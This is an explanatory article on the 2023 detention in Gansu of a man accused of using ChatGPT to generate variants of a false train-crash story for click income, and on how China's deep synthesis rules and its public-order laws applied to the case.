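# The 2023 Gansu detention over a ChatGPT-written train crash story

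## The false story, the detention and the known outcome

On 5 May 2023 police from Gansu, a province in northwest China, detained a man surnamed Hong at his home in Dongguan, in the southern province of Guangdong. They accused him of using ChatGPT to write several versions of a false news story in which a train killed nine workers in Gansu, and of posting them for money on a platform owned by the Chinese search company Baidu. Police announced the detention two days later, and news outlets in China and abroad reported it as the country's first known detention over the use of ChatGPT. Many linked it to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, national rules on AI-generated media that had taken effect that January. Police suspected Hong of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a public-order crime that predates those rules. No outcome of the case has become public.

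### Baijiahao, ChatGPT and criminal detention

Hong's posts appeared on Baijiahao, Baidu's blog-style publishing platform, where account holders can earn money from the traffic their articles draw. Yan's report *用AI洗稿造谣某公司,一网民被广州警方处罚* describes a later, unrelated case in which Guangzhou police punished an internet user for rewriting hostile posts about a company with an AI tool. The user had published more than 230 pieces, which drew over 3.4 million reads in total. A Guangzhou police officer explained in the report that some platforms pay authors according to the clicks and replies an article receives. Authors paid this way have an obvious reason to post the same article from many accounts. Baijiahao hinders this with a duplicate check, which automatically compares each new article with existing ones.

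ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in November 2022, was not available in China. According to the South China Morning Post's report *ChatGPT* (2023), users with Chinese IP addresses (the network addresses that show where a connection comes from) could not reach it directly. The Great Firewall, the state's filtering system for foreign websites, also blocked it. People reached the chatbot through a virtual private network, or VPN, which routes a connection through a server elsewhere. The China Project's *China makes first ChatGPT-related arrest for fake news* adds that the authorities can also punish VPN use. How Hong got access is unknown because the police did not describe it, as Hamilton (2023) pointed out in *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story*.

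Beijing police had already warned the public in February 2023 about "rumours" that ChatGPT might generate, according to a syndicated story on NDTV, an Indian news site. That month, a fake government notice that someone had made with ChatGPT as a joke confused enough people to prompt a police investigation.

Chinese police can detain a criminal suspect on their own authority, but formal arrest is a separate stage that needs the approval of a prosecutor or a court. English-language news reports often use "arrest" for both. In Hong's case, the police wrote that they had taken "criminal coercive measures", which Hamilton explained as their phrase for temporary limits on a suspect's freedom. That wording alone does not show which measure they had applied.

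### From the article to the announcement

The investigation began in Kongtong, a district of Pingliang, Gansu. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Man Uses ChatGPT To Create Fake News, Arrested* (2023), police there noticed an article about nine people killed in a train accident in the district during a three-month campaign against vulgar and false online content. On 25 April they determined that the report was false. They then found versions that gave much the same details but placed the accident elsewhere in the province, in Lanzhou, Longnan, Dingxi or Qingyang. More than twenty Baijiahao accounts had published the versions at about the same time.

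Together the posts had drawn a little over 15,000 clicks. Police described this as wide dissemination, which overstates their reach. That is roughly 700 clicks for each of some twenty accounts, a very small audience compared with the millions of reads in the Guangzhou case. Some outlets gave 15,000 as the count when police noticed the article, and others gave it as the count when the posts were removed. No outlet reported who removed them.

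Police traced the accounts to a company in Shenzhen, which borders Dongguan. Zhang (2023), in *Police in Gansu hold man they say spread fake news*, called it a "WeMedia" company, a Chinese term for small online publishers outside the established press, and identified Hong as its legal representative, the person who formally acts for a company under Chinese law. About ten days after the discovery, police searched Hong's home and computer. Mendoza (2023), in *China makes first known arrest over using ChatGPT to spread fake news*, dated both the search and the detention to 5 May.

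On Sunday 7 May the Gansu police published their account of the case on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, with a photograph of Hong's apartment. Nearly everything in the international coverage comes from this announcement, so the reports are not independent sources. When several of them agree, it is usually because the journalists read the same text in the same way.

### What Hong reportedly admitted

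The only account of how Hong worked comes from police, who attributed it to his confession. According to the South China Morning Post's report of that account, he gave ChatGPT elements of social news stories that had trended in China in past years and used it to quickly produce different versions of one false story. He uploaded these to Baijiahao accounts he had acquired. The posts got past the duplicate check because their wording differed.

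Hong's motive was reportedly money. He told investigators that friends on WeChat had shown him how to make money from clicks, according to Bloomberg's *China arrests ChatGPT user who faked deadly train crash story* (2023). Zhang reported that Hong had bought many accounts, hoping to earn money from heavy traffic. Sixth Tone wrote that the posts did bring him some income, but police did not disclose the sum. It was probably not large, since the posts drew only 15,000 clicks.

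Summaries of the confession differ on how Hong used the chatbot. Bloomberg reported that he used it to modify viral news articles, which he then reposted. The South China Morning Post, The China Project and Mendoza reported that he prompted it with material from old stories and it generated a new, invented one. Cao and Woo wrote in the Reuters story *China reports first arrest over fake news generated by ChatGPT* that he edited ChatGPT's output before uploading it. These accounts may describe parts of one routine, or they may reflect different readings of a condensed police text. None of the outlets reproduced a prompt or an unedited output, so it is impossible to tell whether Hong supplied the nine deaths and the train or the chatbot put them together from his material.

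Sixth Tone's statement that Hong used ChatGPT to draft reports "based on social news keywords over the past few years" could also be misread to mean that Hong had done this for several years. ChatGPT had existed for less than six months, and other coverage of the case makes clear that "the past few years" refers to when the news stories appeared.

It is fair to question Hong's confession, because he made it in custody and police publicised it two days after detaining him, before any court had examined it. None of the reports includes a comment from him or a lawyer. Some of the account does not depend on his word, since police could establish from records who controlled the accounts and who represented the company, and the posts themselves were public. But the public evidence that he used ChatGPT and got advice from friends is what police say he told them. Police searched his computer, but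 the coverage does not mention anything they found on it.

### Where the reports conflict

The most visible discrepancy is in the number of accounts. Sixth Tone and Hamilton gave 21, as did CGTN's *China makes first arrest of man using ChatGPT* (2023), from China's state broadcaster. Cao and Woo, citing the police statement, gave 25, with IP addresses in different places. The police may have issued more than one statement, which could explain the difference, since Cao and Woo credited the Pingliang city police, whereas Bloomberg and Mendoza credited the provincial force. More outlets gave the lower figure, but because their reports share an origin, this is only a modest reason to prefer it. Nothing else in the case depends on which figure is right.

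Whether Hong was "detained" or "arrested" matters more, and the reports differ. Sixth Tone used "arrested" in its headline. CGTN reported that he had been "arrested and charged", although the same article opens by calling him detained and closes by noting that the case required further investigation. Zhang, writing for the state-run *China Daily* the day after the announcement, used "detained". The evidence supports only "detained on suspicion of". The announcement came just two days after the search of Hong's home, the police used the general phrase about coercive measures, and no report mentions a prosecutor's approval. A formal charge would have come later still, from prosecutors, after the police had finished investigating.

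Cao and Woo also described Hong as "a man in China's Gansu province", and The China Project described him as a man from Gansu. He lived in Dongguan, and police detained him there. The descriptions probably arose because the police force and the story's setting were both in Gansu. He may have come from Gansu originally, but no report includes any detail supporting this. The China Project similarly placed his company in Dongguan, where he lived, while Zhang and CGTN placed it in Shenzhen.

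Reports link 25 April to different events. Sixth Tone says police established that day that the article was false, Cao and Woo say the story went online that day, and CGTN gives it as the date of the invented accident. All three may be right if the posts claimed the accident had happened that same day and police identified them as false within hours.

Bloomberg wrote that the suspected offence carries "at least five years in prison". But NDTV, whose report follows the South China Morning Post's, gave five years as the normal maximum, with up to ten in especially severe cases.

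### The accident of 2021

The false story, as police described it, was about a train hitting people who were working on the ground, though headlines about a fake "train crash" suggest a derailment or a collision with passengers among the dead. A real accident of the kind police described had killed nine people in Gansu in 2021. The Deep Dive's *China Arrests Man Over Release of ChatGPT-Generated Fake News*, a short item based on the Reuters story, mentioned the 2021 accident and its death toll, which reports from the time confirm.

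At 5:18 a.m. on Friday 4 June 2021, a passenger train struck and killed nine railway workers in Gansu. According to Caixin's *Nine Killed After Being Struck by Train in Northwest China* (2021), the workers were doing track maintenance, and K596 was an ordinary train on a line outside the high-speed network, designed for speeds of up to 160 kilometres an hour. Pilbara News' *Nine rail workers killed by train in China*, citing the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that the accident happened on a curve in the city of Jinchang. More than fifty people had been repairing a closed section of track. It was not clear why the nine were on the neighbouring track, which was open to trains in the other direction. The Business Standard's *Nine dead in China after train crashes into railway workers* reported that people in China asked online how this could have happened when the driver should have known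 about the maintenance work.

The false story of 2023 has the same province, death toll and manner of death as this accident. The date and place differ, since Jinchang is not among the locations that Sixth Tone listed. The victims' occupation may also differ. CGTN called the invented victims road workers and Cao and Woo called them construction workers, while the people killed in 2021 were railway maintenance workers. This difference is weak evidence, however, because it comes from comparing paraphrases of a Chinese text with a news agency's English wording.

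If Hong did feed ChatGPT trending stories from past years, the 2021 Jinchang accident is an obvious candidate. The posts would then have reused a real disaster with new dates and place names, which is closer to Bloomberg's account of a man reworking old news than to the idea of a chatbot inventing a disaster from nothing. This is an inference, since police do not name the accident as a source in any of the reports, and The Deep Dive did not claim that it was one.

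### The outcome

Cao and Woo, CGTN and The China Project all reported in May 2023 that police were still investigating the case. No known later report in Chinese or English records a formal arrest, an indictment, a trial, a sentence or a release. It is not known how long Hong stayed in custody or whether his company faced any penalty.

Later official writing does not report the outcome of Hong's case either. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), who are serving Beijing police officers, survey the field in *Research on artificial intelligence crime and China's countermeasures*. They mention that police in Gansu, Sichuan and elsewhere have published cases of people making rumours with AI, but they do not name Hong or report how any of the Gansu cases ended. Prosecutors may have dropped the matter, or a Gansu court may have convicted him without the news reaching any of the outlets that had covered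 his detention, and the public record does not favour either possibility.

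## Whether the deep synthesis rules were enforced

Without an indictment or a judgment, the only evidence of which law the police applied to Hong is their announcement, the text of the Deep Synthesis Provisions and how similar cases have been handled since. The Provisions prohibit what Hong reportedly did, if they covered ChatGPT at all. But police held him on suspicion of a crime under a different law, and the Provisions set no penalty for a user like him.

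The official text of the rules is the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022). The administration, the country's internet regulator, issued it with the agreement of the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, hosts an unofficial English translation by the website China Law Translate, titled *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

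### "Since" the rules or "under" them

The case for enforcement begins with the police. According to The China Project, they said in their statement that Hong's detention was the first since the rules took effect in January. Police could have announced a detention over a false story without mentioning the rules, so the mention suggests that they saw a connection. CGTN also called the case the first of its kind since January, and described what the rules require of providers and users. Hamilton, in a report with the Associated Press, went further and called it "one of the first enforcement actions" under the new law. CNBC reported that it appeared to be the first, according to the summary in GigaLaw's *Chinese Police Arrest Man for Using ChatGPT to Create Fake News Article*.

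A detention "since" the rules took effect on 10 January 2023 was not necessarily made "under" them, because it could have had another legal basis. The remarks The China Project attributes to police support only the claim about timing. The South China Morning Post, which quoted the statement, made a similar claim in its own words, but limited it to publicly known detentions. None of the reports quotes police citing an article of the Provisions, so the journalists appear to have made the step from "since" to "under" themselves.

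### The articles applied to Hong

Many outlets called the Provisions "deepfake" rules, and both CGTN and the South China Morning Post described the labelling duty as one for videos and photos. But Article 23 defines deep synthesis technology to include generative algorithms that make text. Its examples include composing passages, changing the style of a text and answering questions in dialogue. The definition covers editing as well as generating, so it applies whether Hong had ChatGPT invent the train story or rework an old one.

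Article 6 bars organisations and individuals from using a deep synthesis service to make or spread information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, or for prohibited activities such as disturbing social order. It also bars providers and users from using such a service to make, copy, publish or spread false news. Cao and Woo therefore correctly reported that the ban on false news applies to users as well as providers.

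Under Article 23, a user is any organisation or individual that makes or spreads information with a deep synthesis service. That describes Hong, and perhaps his company. The ban on false news does not require profit, intent or harm. The Provisions do not define false news, but an invented report of nine deaths very likely counts. If the police account is true, Hong probably broke Article 6. This is an inference from the text, and it depends on ChatGPT counting as a deep synthesis service. No authority is known to have published such a finding.

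In the Chinese text, Article 2 of the Provisions covers the use of deep synthesis technology to provide internet information services "within the territory of the People's Republic of China", a phrase missing from the English translation in AGORA. Article 2 also defines "deep synthesis service" for the rest of the document. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. If that put the chatbot outside Article 2, Hong was not using a deep synthesis service in the legal sense, and Article 6 did not apply to him.

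The duties in the Provisions are written for a provider that operates openly in China. Article 9 requires the provider to verify users' identities through mobile numbers, identity cards or similar means. Article 10 requires it to review what users type and what the system produces, keep logs, and report illegal content to the authorities. OpenAI kept Chinese users out and was not going to do any of this. A regulator could still argue that OpenAI in effect provided its service in China whenever someone there managed to use it.

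The other answer is to treat Hong's own business as the service. He presumably worked in Guangdong, and he used the technology to supply articles to the public, which fits the literal wording of Article 2. But this would make him a provider, and the drafters had already created the category of user for people who publish what a tool writes. Neither answer is convincing enough to settle the question, and no report indicates that police or a court considered it.

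The press coverage stressed the labelling duty, but that duty does not support the claim that the rules were enforced. Article 17 requires providers of "smart dialogue" and "smart writing" services to conspicuously label output that could mislead the public, so Hong would not have breached it by posting unlabelled text. Article 18 prohibits anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal the required labels, but there is no sign that ChatGPT's text carried one.

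Article 22, on penalties, is the largest obstacle to treating the detention as enforcement of the Provisions. Its first paragraph makes providers and the companies that give them technical support, but not users, punishable under "relevant laws and administrative regulations" for violating the Provisions. The second paragraph, which doesn't specify whom it covers, provides for police penalties under public-security rules when conduct violates those rules, and for criminal liability when it amounts to a crime. This paragraph can apply to a user, but only for conduct that another law already punishes.

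The only sanction the Provisions aim directly at users is in Article 10, which requires a provider that finds illegal content to act against the user responsible, for example by issuing a warning, restricting functions, or suspending or closing the account. OpenAI provided the tool in Hong's case. Baidu hosted the articles, but nothing suggests that it supplied the software used to write them, so Article 10 probably gave it no duty over these posts.

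One argument for calling the detention enforcement is that the drafters meant the rules to work through the second paragraph of Article 22. On this view, police who detain someone for a crime committed by breaking Article 6 are enforcing that article in the only way available. Hamilton's description is defensible in that loose sense. But although the Provisions may have described Hong's conduct, they gave police no new power over him. Police could have detained him for the same suspected crime a year earlier, before the Provisions existed.

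Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and the founder of China Law Translate, similarly told The China Project that China already had ample law for punishing speech it disliked, and that the deep synthesis rules had "incorporated existing content law into the content-generation context". The first prohibition in Article 6 supports this, because it bans using AI to make content that other laws already ban, however it is made. The separate ban on false news is worded more broadly, but Article 22 leaves its enforcement against users to the same older laws.

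Daum also suggested that the technology in Hong's case might be useful "as a way of drawing attention to the emerging rules". That would explain why police might mention rules they were not applying. Four weeks before the detention was announced, the Cyberspace Administration had also released draft rules on generative AI services. A case involving ChatGPT was a good opportunity for publicity, although nothing in the reports shows that police intended this.

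### Which "first" it was

The coverage contains several different claims to a first, and each has to be judged separately. Cao and Woo make the broadest claim, that this was China's first arrest in an AI-related investigation. This is almost certainly wrong. Gao and colleagues, the Beijing police officers, write that police have seen cases of people using AI to commit crimes since 2015, and that the number has grown every year. Eight years of such cases very likely led to at least one arrest.

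The claim that Hong's was the first known detention over the use of ChatGPT has held up better. The South China Morning Post wrote that it "may be" the first, and no earlier case has come to light. Earlier detentions may have gone unreported, because police choose which cases to publicise. Some later cases were only local firsts. In June 2023, police in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, began investigating a group that had used ChatGPT to help make fake videos for profit, including one of an industrial park fire that never happened. *Gang uses artificial intelligence to profit off fake videos* (Ma, 2023) called it the first case of its kind in Zhejiang.

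Police had investigated a text written by ChatGPT before Hong's case. In February 2023, they looked into a joke notice that had spread online in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, on the 16th. The notice announced that the city would stop restricting cars by number plate on 1 March. This was plausible because the city had suspended most of the restrictions in December and had not given a definite date for their return. According to Sixth Tone's *A ChatGPT Gag Gone Wrong, a Police Probe, and a Sheepish Apology*, the notice gave three detailed reasons for the change.

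The next day, a local radio station traced the fake news about the abolition of driving restrictions to a resident who had asked ChatGPT to write it as a news report and shared screenshots in a WeChat group. The resident was testing whether the chatbot could write Chinese news, and unsuspecting friends and neighbours passed the text on, according to *Abolition of driving restrictions 'fake news' created by ChatGPT* (Ma, 2023). Hangzhou police were looking into it. The resident apologised to the group for having "inconvenienced the government", according to a screenshot quoted in Zhuang's *Police in China warn against ChatGPT ‘rumours’ and scams*.

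The Deep Synthesis Provisions had then been in force for five weeks. Article 6 bans making false news with a deep synthesis service and has no exception for jokes or tests, so the resident's legal position was much like Hong's. The reports mention an apology but no detention. The outcome of the Hangzhou inquiry is unknown, which limits the comparison. The obvious differences between the two cases are that Hong reportedly wanted money and used more than twenty accounts to get it. These facts do not matter under Article 6 but are more relevant to a public-order charge.

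### The labelling measures of 2025

Two years after Hong's detention, a person in his position would have faced a further duty under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Administration issued the measures with three other government bodies in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. They build on Articles 16 and 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions by specifying what the labels must look like. A provider must put a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of a generated text, or display one prominently around it. It must also identify itself and the item in a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the file.

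Platforms that publish other people's content must now also check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content AI-generated, the platform tells readers that it may be. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

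Article 10 of the measures requires users who publish AI-generated content to declare it and to use the platform's labelling function. It also forbids anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide labels. The measures therefore bind users, even though Article 2 describes their scope in terms of service providers. They bind users only weakly, because Article 13 sets no penalty of its own and leaves violations to the relevant authorities under other laws and rules. Article 9 also allows a provider to supply text without a visible label at a user's request, as long as the user agreement makes the user's labelling duty clear and the provider keeps a log for at least six months.

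None of this could apply to Hong in 2023. If he posted the same articles on Baijiahao today, he would have to declare them as AI-generated. The check for hidden labels might well miss them, because text pasted from a chat window does not carry a file's metadata, so Baidu would have to rely on his honesty or its own detection. A declaration would not have made the story lawful, because Article 6 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions has no exception for labelled false news.

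### How police and regulators have handled AI rumours since

Ten police cases from 2026 give a better idea of how much the Provisions matter in cases like Hong's. The cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published them on 24 November that year, and the state news agency Xinhua republished them. All ten involved people using AI tools to make and spread rumours. Police took criminal measures in three cases and imposed administrative penalties, meaning fines or short detentions without a criminal trial, in the other seven.

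The first of the criminal cases resembles Hong's. A person surnamed Ma posted an AI-made video of a glass-bottomed bridge collapsing at the Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon, a tourist site in Hunan province, to gain followers and traffic. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) translates the police action as "criminal compulsory measures", much the same phrase Gansu police used about Hong. The other two criminal cases involved a fake video of a flooded night market in Guangzhou and a man who used AI to show himself in police uniform. The seven lesser cases included an invented norovirus outbreak and a forged post by an entertainer.

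The bureau added a legal note to its list, quoting one article of the public-security law and one of the Criminal Law. Both apply to false information however it is made. The note cites neither the Deep Synthesis Provisions nor the labelling measures. It is public education and may not give the full legal basis for each case. For instance, the man in police uniform does not obviously fit the quoted Criminal Law article, which covers false reports of dangers, epidemics, disasters and police emergencies. Even so, the police ministry had helped issue both sets of rules and left them out of a warning specifically about AI.

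The doubt about foreign services does not arise in a case from Shehong, a city in Sichuan province, because the chatbot involved, Doubao, is Chinese. The Paper's *女子用AI编爆款假新闻被处罚 一年牟利15元* (2026) reports that a woman surnamed Dong asked Doubao for a true and verifiable news story about an act of bravery, with a sensational headline. Doubao wrote that a supermarket worker in Shehong had disarmed a drunken man with a knife, and Dong posted the story, hoping to earn money from traffic. Police found that the incident had not happened.

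Doubao operates openly in mainland China, so the Provisions apply to it under Article 2, and Dong was clearly a user under Article 23. Police nevertheless penalised her under the public-security law, and The Paper does not mention the Provisions or any action against the chatbot's provider. If police did not rely on the rules where they clearly applied, police in Gansu are less likely to have relied on them in a case involving a chatbot that may have been outside the rules' scope.

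Five cases that police in Shanxi province published in June 2026 are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. All five ended in administrative penalties, according to CCTV News' *利用AI工具造谣传谣 5起典型案例公布* (2026), and two concerned AI-assisted stories about fatal road accidents that had not happened. The report does not name the law that police applied, so little can be inferred from its not mentioning the Provisions. One of the five cases, about a man surnamed Xing who used a politician's likeness to sell goods in a livestream, also appears to be the last case on the ministry's list, so the Shanxi cases are not wholly separate evidence.

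The internet regulator's actions look more like what the Provisions describe. In September 2026 Xinhua published the Cyberspace Administration's results from the second phase of a campaign against the misuse of AI. Regulators and platforms had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The administration said the user accounts it gave as examples had been dealt with "by law and by agreement", which in Chinese is the same phrase Article 10 of the Provisions uses for a provider's measures against users. Websites and apps that refused to correct violations faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure.

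## The public-order charge and the dispute over policing false news

Article 293 of the Criminal Law, under which police held Hong, mostly concerns physical disorder. In *Blurring Social Order With Public Sentiment*, Li and Hallin (2024) list four kinds of conduct that count as picking quarrels and provoking trouble: beating people, chasing or intimidating them, seizing or wrecking property, and creating a disturbance in a public place that seriously disrupts public order. Only the last could plausibly apply to a news story.

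The usual maximum for the charge is five years in prison. Bloomberg gave the penalty as "at least five years", which fits only the higher range of five to ten years. That range applies to someone who gathers others to commit such acts repeatedly and seriously disrupts social order. No report mentions accomplices, so Hong probably faced the lower range.

The offence grew out of "hooliganism", a crime in the 1979 code that covered group fights, insults to women and consensual sex between people of the same sex. Hooliganism was punishable by seven years in prison or death, according to the South China Morning Post's *Picking quarrels and provoking trouble*. Legislators abolished it in 1997 and made picking quarrels a separate crime. Critics call picking quarrels a "pocket crime" because so much fits into it. English sources also translate the offence as "breach of the peace", "disturbing the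 peace" or "affray".

### The 2013 extension to the internet

In September 2013 the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the top prosecuting body, issued a judicial interpretation (official guidance on how to apply a law) that extended the offence to false information online. Its main provisions, printed in the *Zhengzhou Evening News* the next day, cover anyone who spreads false information online, or organises others to spread it, if they fabricated it or knew it was fabricated. The person must also have made a disturbance and caused serious disorder. To make this fit Article 293, the interpretation treats cyberspace as a public place.

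Serious disorder is the hardest requirement to match to the known facts about Hong. No report of the case describes panic, a crowd or an emergency call-out. Bloomberg reported that police based his liability for a "major crime" on how widely people had shared and viewed the posts, but 15,000 clicks measure audience size, not disorder. *China's new rules for online expression* (Creemers, 2013) explains that the interpretation contains a numerical test of 5,000 views or 500 reposts. That test is for defamation, and Hong's story is not known to have defamed anyone.

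The offence also does not require profit or a cheated victim, because it concerns what a person publishes and its effect on public order. Hong reportedly wanted to make money from clicks, but he could have faced the same charge if he had posted the story for nothing. Under a separate rule in the interpretation, people who take payment for publishing information they know to be false commit the crime of illegal business operations once an individual's turnover reaches 50,000 yuan or the illegal gains reach 20,000 yuan. Police did not mention any paying client of Hong's, and his posts are unlikely to have earned that much.

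One of the first people convicted under the interpretation had also invented a story about a rail disaster. Qin Zhihui, who worked for an online marketing company, wrote in August 2011 that the government had paid more than 200 million yuan to the family of a foreign passenger killed in a train collision near Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province. Users reposted the claim about 12,000 times, according to China Daily (2014). In 2014 a Beijing court sentenced Qin to two years for defamation and one for picking quarrels, the Shanghai news site Shine reported. Li and Hallin write that the court was concerned that the false information had led internet users to question the government's credibility. Qin's one-year sentence for picking quarrels is a rough guide to the sentence Hong, whose story spread much less, might have received if convicted.

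### Which law fits an invented train accident

In its November 2026 list of AI rumours, the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau quoted two other provisions that deal more directly with false reports.

| Provision | Conduct | Effect required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Law, Article 293 | Creating a disturbance in a public place, including online | Serious disorder | Up to five years; five to ten for gathering others to do it repeatedly |
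| Criminal Law, Article 291-1(2) | Inventing a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency and spreading it through the media, or knowingly spreading such a report | Serious disruption of social order | Up to three years; three to seven if the consequences are serious |
| Public-security law, Article 29 | Deliberately disturbing public order by spreading rumours, falsely reporting such events or other means | Disturbance of public order | Five to ten days' detention and a possible fine of up to 1,000 yuan; in lighter cases, up to five days or a fine |

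Article 291-1(2) fits the case more naturally than Article 293, because a train killing nine workers is easy to describe as a disaster. It is also the more specific crime, and legislators added it in 2015, two years after the interpretation, so it would be odd to use the general one instead. But Creemers noted that the interpretation requires the heaviest applicable punishment when false information falls under several crimes. In an ordinary case that favours Article 293, which has a maximum sentence of five years instead of three. Under Article 293, police also don't have to argue that an accident at work counts as a disaster.

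Police gave no public reason for their choice of charge, and it did not bind prosecutors or the court. *State Prosecutions of Speech in the People's Republic of China* (Farris, 2022), a collection of translated case documents, includes a 2001 case in which prosecutors charged a man with inciting subversion and the court convicted him of a different crime.

The current text of Article 29 comes from a June 2025 revision, so it was not in force when police detained Hong. However, police could already use short detentions against false statements. Farris summarises a 2020 case in which police detained an internet user surnamed Wang for five days for "factually incorrect statements" in a chat group. Both crimes require serious disruption, and none is on record here, so the public facts about Hong seem to fit an administrative penalty better.

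In 2026, police often went no further than administrative penalties. On 10 August the ministry's cybersecurity bureau published 15 cases of rumours about floods and other disasters, all of which ended in such penalties. In one case, someone invented a flash flood that killed more than 100 people to get attention, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors, China's cybersecurity authority reveals* (2026). This is very similar to what Hong reportedly did, but the invented death toll was far higher and the police response was lighter than criminal detention.

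A list of 14 cases about businesses followed on 18 August. In one, a man surnamed Xue had used AI tools to make a fake video of a car crash. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) reported administrative penalties in most of the cases and criminal charges against one person. The November list had a higher proportion of criminal cases, at three of ten.

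These lists are a limited guide, because police choose which cases to publish, and the report on the flood story omits how many people read the story. Hong's use of more than twenty accounts may explain why police treated him more severely. The outcome of his case is also unknown, so he may have received a light penalty or none.

### The argument for policing the story

A false report of nine deaths can do harm even if few people read it. Hong's versions named real places, where readers might have had relatives working on the roads or railways. Local police and rescue services would have had to find out whether anyone needed help. In one case from the flood list, a man in Shenzhen used AI to alter official typhoon safety notices, and his posts affected disaster relief, according to Global Times.

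The commercial motive matters to this argument, although the charge does not require one, because someone who earns money from clicks has a reason to invent more disasters. Hong's story, as police described it, also had little value as speech. It did not expose wrongdoing or express an opinion, and it misinformed anyone who believed it.

Chinese officials made a similar case when the interpretation came out. Xinhua's *Fighting online rumors will protect free speech* (2013) argued that freedom of speech does not include the freedom to make up rumours. China Daily (2013) reported that Sun Jungong, a spokesman for the top court, promised that people who helped expose corruption online would not face charges over inaccuracies. The charge would be much easier to defend if prosecutors had kept that promise.

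### True reports and criticism under the same charge

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2013) warned that the interpretation was so vague that the authorities could jail anyone who exposed official wrongdoing. To test how courts used it, Li and Hallin later coded 554 judgments from September 2013 to the end of 2021, including 226 for picking quarrels. Of those 226, 98.7% ended in a guilty verdict. Specific officials or party and state leaders were the alleged victims in about seven out of ten. Only 25 concerned hyping a public event or person, the group in which they mostly found commercial promoters and streamers chasing clicks.

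Hong's alleged conduct therefore belongs to a small part of what courts have punished under this charge. Li and Hallin also found that judges were less concerned with whether the content was true than with the attention it drew and the disruption that might follow. The interpretation requires the information to be false, but a court that spends little time checking this can convict someone for an accurate report.

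The judgment against the journalist Zhang Zhan shows how little a court may say on this point. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced Zhang to four years for spreading "a large amount of false information" on X and YouTube. It relied on the public-disturbance item of Article 293 and on the interpretation's clause about false information, the same rules that fit the accusation against Hong. Human Rights in China's *Zhang Zhan Judgment Accuses Her of "Picking Quarrels and Provoking Trouble"* includes the full text.

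The judgment does not describe the content of any of the posts. Its only specific evidence of falsity is a statement from a Shenzhen funeral home that it had found no sign of a situation Zhang described in a live broadcast. The court recorded views, comments and shares but did not describe any disorder, and China blocks both platforms. Zhang had already served four years for the same offence after reporting on the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, and the court increased the new sentence because of that conviction.

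Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, told The China Project that the charge is "not as vague as everybody says", because prosecutors must show one of the four kinds of conduct. But he added that the authorities had often treated cyberspace as a public place, and had used the charge against true news and critical opinions about leaders.

Clarke's remark holds for the wording of Article 293, which is narrower than the phrase "picking quarrels" suggests. It is less convincing for online speech, where almost any post counts as being in a "public place" and the only real limit is serious disorder, which is undefined. Kiyoutes, in *A Comparative Study of the Legal Evolution and Cognate Offenses*, still calls the regulation of the offence "ambiguous and open-ended".

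Courts sometimes restrain the police. One cancelled Wang's five-day detention because the posts were meant to persuade others in the group, not to spread rumours. Another ordered police to apologise to and compensate a pharmacy owner they had jailed over banners about corrupt officials. But both cases were challenges to administrative penalties. People prosecuted on the criminal charge are almost always convicted, according to Li and Hallin's figures.

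The charge also covers matters far from national politics. Sixth Tone's *Xiamen Man Sentenced to 3 Years for Relentlessly Slandering Hospital* describes a man convicted after spreading rumours about a hospital for years following a dispute with its staff. One can reasonably think that police should have been able to stop Hong's story and still object to their using this charge to do it. A narrower law on false reports of disasters was available, though it too would leave the authorities to decide what was false.

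### Rail accidents and the question of truth

Official statements about train accidents have been a sensitive subject in China since the Wenzhou collision of July 2011, which killed at least 38 people. The government faced accusations of a cover-up and public anger over how it had released information. This history helps explain why police might act quickly on a false story about a train crash, but it also gives readers a reason to doubt an official denial.

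Gizmodo's *Police in China Arrest Man for Allegedly Lying About a Train Crash* raised the possibility that officials could discredit real news by calling it AI-generated. It noted that Gansu police had reportedly arrested a teenager in 2013 for spreading "rumours" after he questioned their investigation of a man's death. There is no evidence that officials disguised a real accident in Hong's case, but falsely calling real news AI-generated is easy. Police punished one man in the August 2026 business list, a private individual, for making that false claim about a company's genuine driving video. If police made such a claim themselves, nobody would be in a similar position to correct them.

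Most of the evidence that Hong's story was false comes from police. No outlet described checking with the railway, a hospital or local residents. The story's different versions offer some support, because they placed much the same accident in five different parts of Gansu, and at most one of them could have been true.

A real accident of this size is also unlikely to have stayed hidden. State television reported the 2021 accident in Gansu. After a deadly fire at a Beijing hospital in April 2023, censors quickly removed posts about it, but state-approved outlets reported it within hours, according to The China Project. Nine deaths in April 2023 would have left families and colleagues, but no known report mentions any. The story was very probably false, although no one outside the police appears to have checked it.

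## Whether ChatGPT made a difference

The public-order charge against Hong would also fit a false story written without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have mattered. The China Project asked Daum and Clarke, whose answers seem at first to conflict. Daum said the outcome would have been the same if Hong had made up the story "the old-fashioned way". Clarke thought ChatGPT had made an important difference because it can reword one unwelcome story in many ways. He said Hong could have written a hundred versions himself, but that would take a lot of time, and hiring a hundred people to do it would cost money.

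Daum was talking about the law and Clarke about cost and detection, so both can be right. Daum himself said that AI makes such content cheaper and easier to produce, but that the content was always illegal. Gao and colleagues, the Beijing police officers, likewise write that AI models have lowered the cost of generating false information, and that AI-made rumours are still prosecuted under existing offences such as defamation and fraud. Unlike Daum, they consider this reliance on existing law a weakness of Chinese law.

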